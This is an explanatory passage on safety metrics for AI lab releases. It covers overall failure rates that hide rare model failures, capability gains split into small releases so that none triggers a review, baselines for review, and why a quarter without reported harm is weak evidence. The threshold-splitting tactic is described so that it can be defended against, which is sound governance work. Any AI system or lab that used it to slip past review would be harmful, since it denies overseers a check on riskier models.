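A lab's overall failure rate can obscure dangerous releases among trivial ones. Suppose a lab makes 5,000 releases in a year and 25 fail, a rate of 0.5%. Four of the releases are new models, and one of those fails. The failure rate for models is 25%, although four cases are too few to estimate it well. The 0.5% figure comes almost entirely from app updates, so a manager shouldn't use it to justify launching the next model quickly. The lab should track each kind of change separately and report how much harm failures cause as well as how often they occur. Harvey also recommends using several measures that are in tension with one another, so that a team can't improve them all by gaming one.

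Splitting a gain into small releases, whether deliberately or through an ordinary upgrade schedule, can keep each one below the level that triggers a review. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's paper on pacing, gives capability scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 133 for version 3.6 and 140 for version 3.7. Neither step would have triggered a rule that required review for a gain of eight points over the previous release, even though the total gain was ten. A rule based on pretraining loss would not have triggered a review either, because all three models had nearly the same loss.

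The remedy is to compare each model with the last one that had a full review. Version 3.7 would then have triggered the rule. Anthropic's current policy partly does this by comparing each new model with those whose risks the company has analysed publicly. But even a short analysis published with a minor release could raise the baseline for the next one. The company's regular risk reports are a second check because they cover all its public models, however small the steps between them.

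A period without reported failures can also mislead. If a lab makes 50 filter updates without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 6% per update (the upper end of a one-sided 95% range). That record is useful evidence because filter failures are usually noticed. A lack of reports after the release of a dangerous model is much weaker evidence. If each misuse has only a 10% chance of being discovered, there is a 59% chance that a lab will hear about none of five serious cases. Before a lab uses a quarter without reported harm to justify a faster pace, it needs to estimate how much of the harm it would have noticed.
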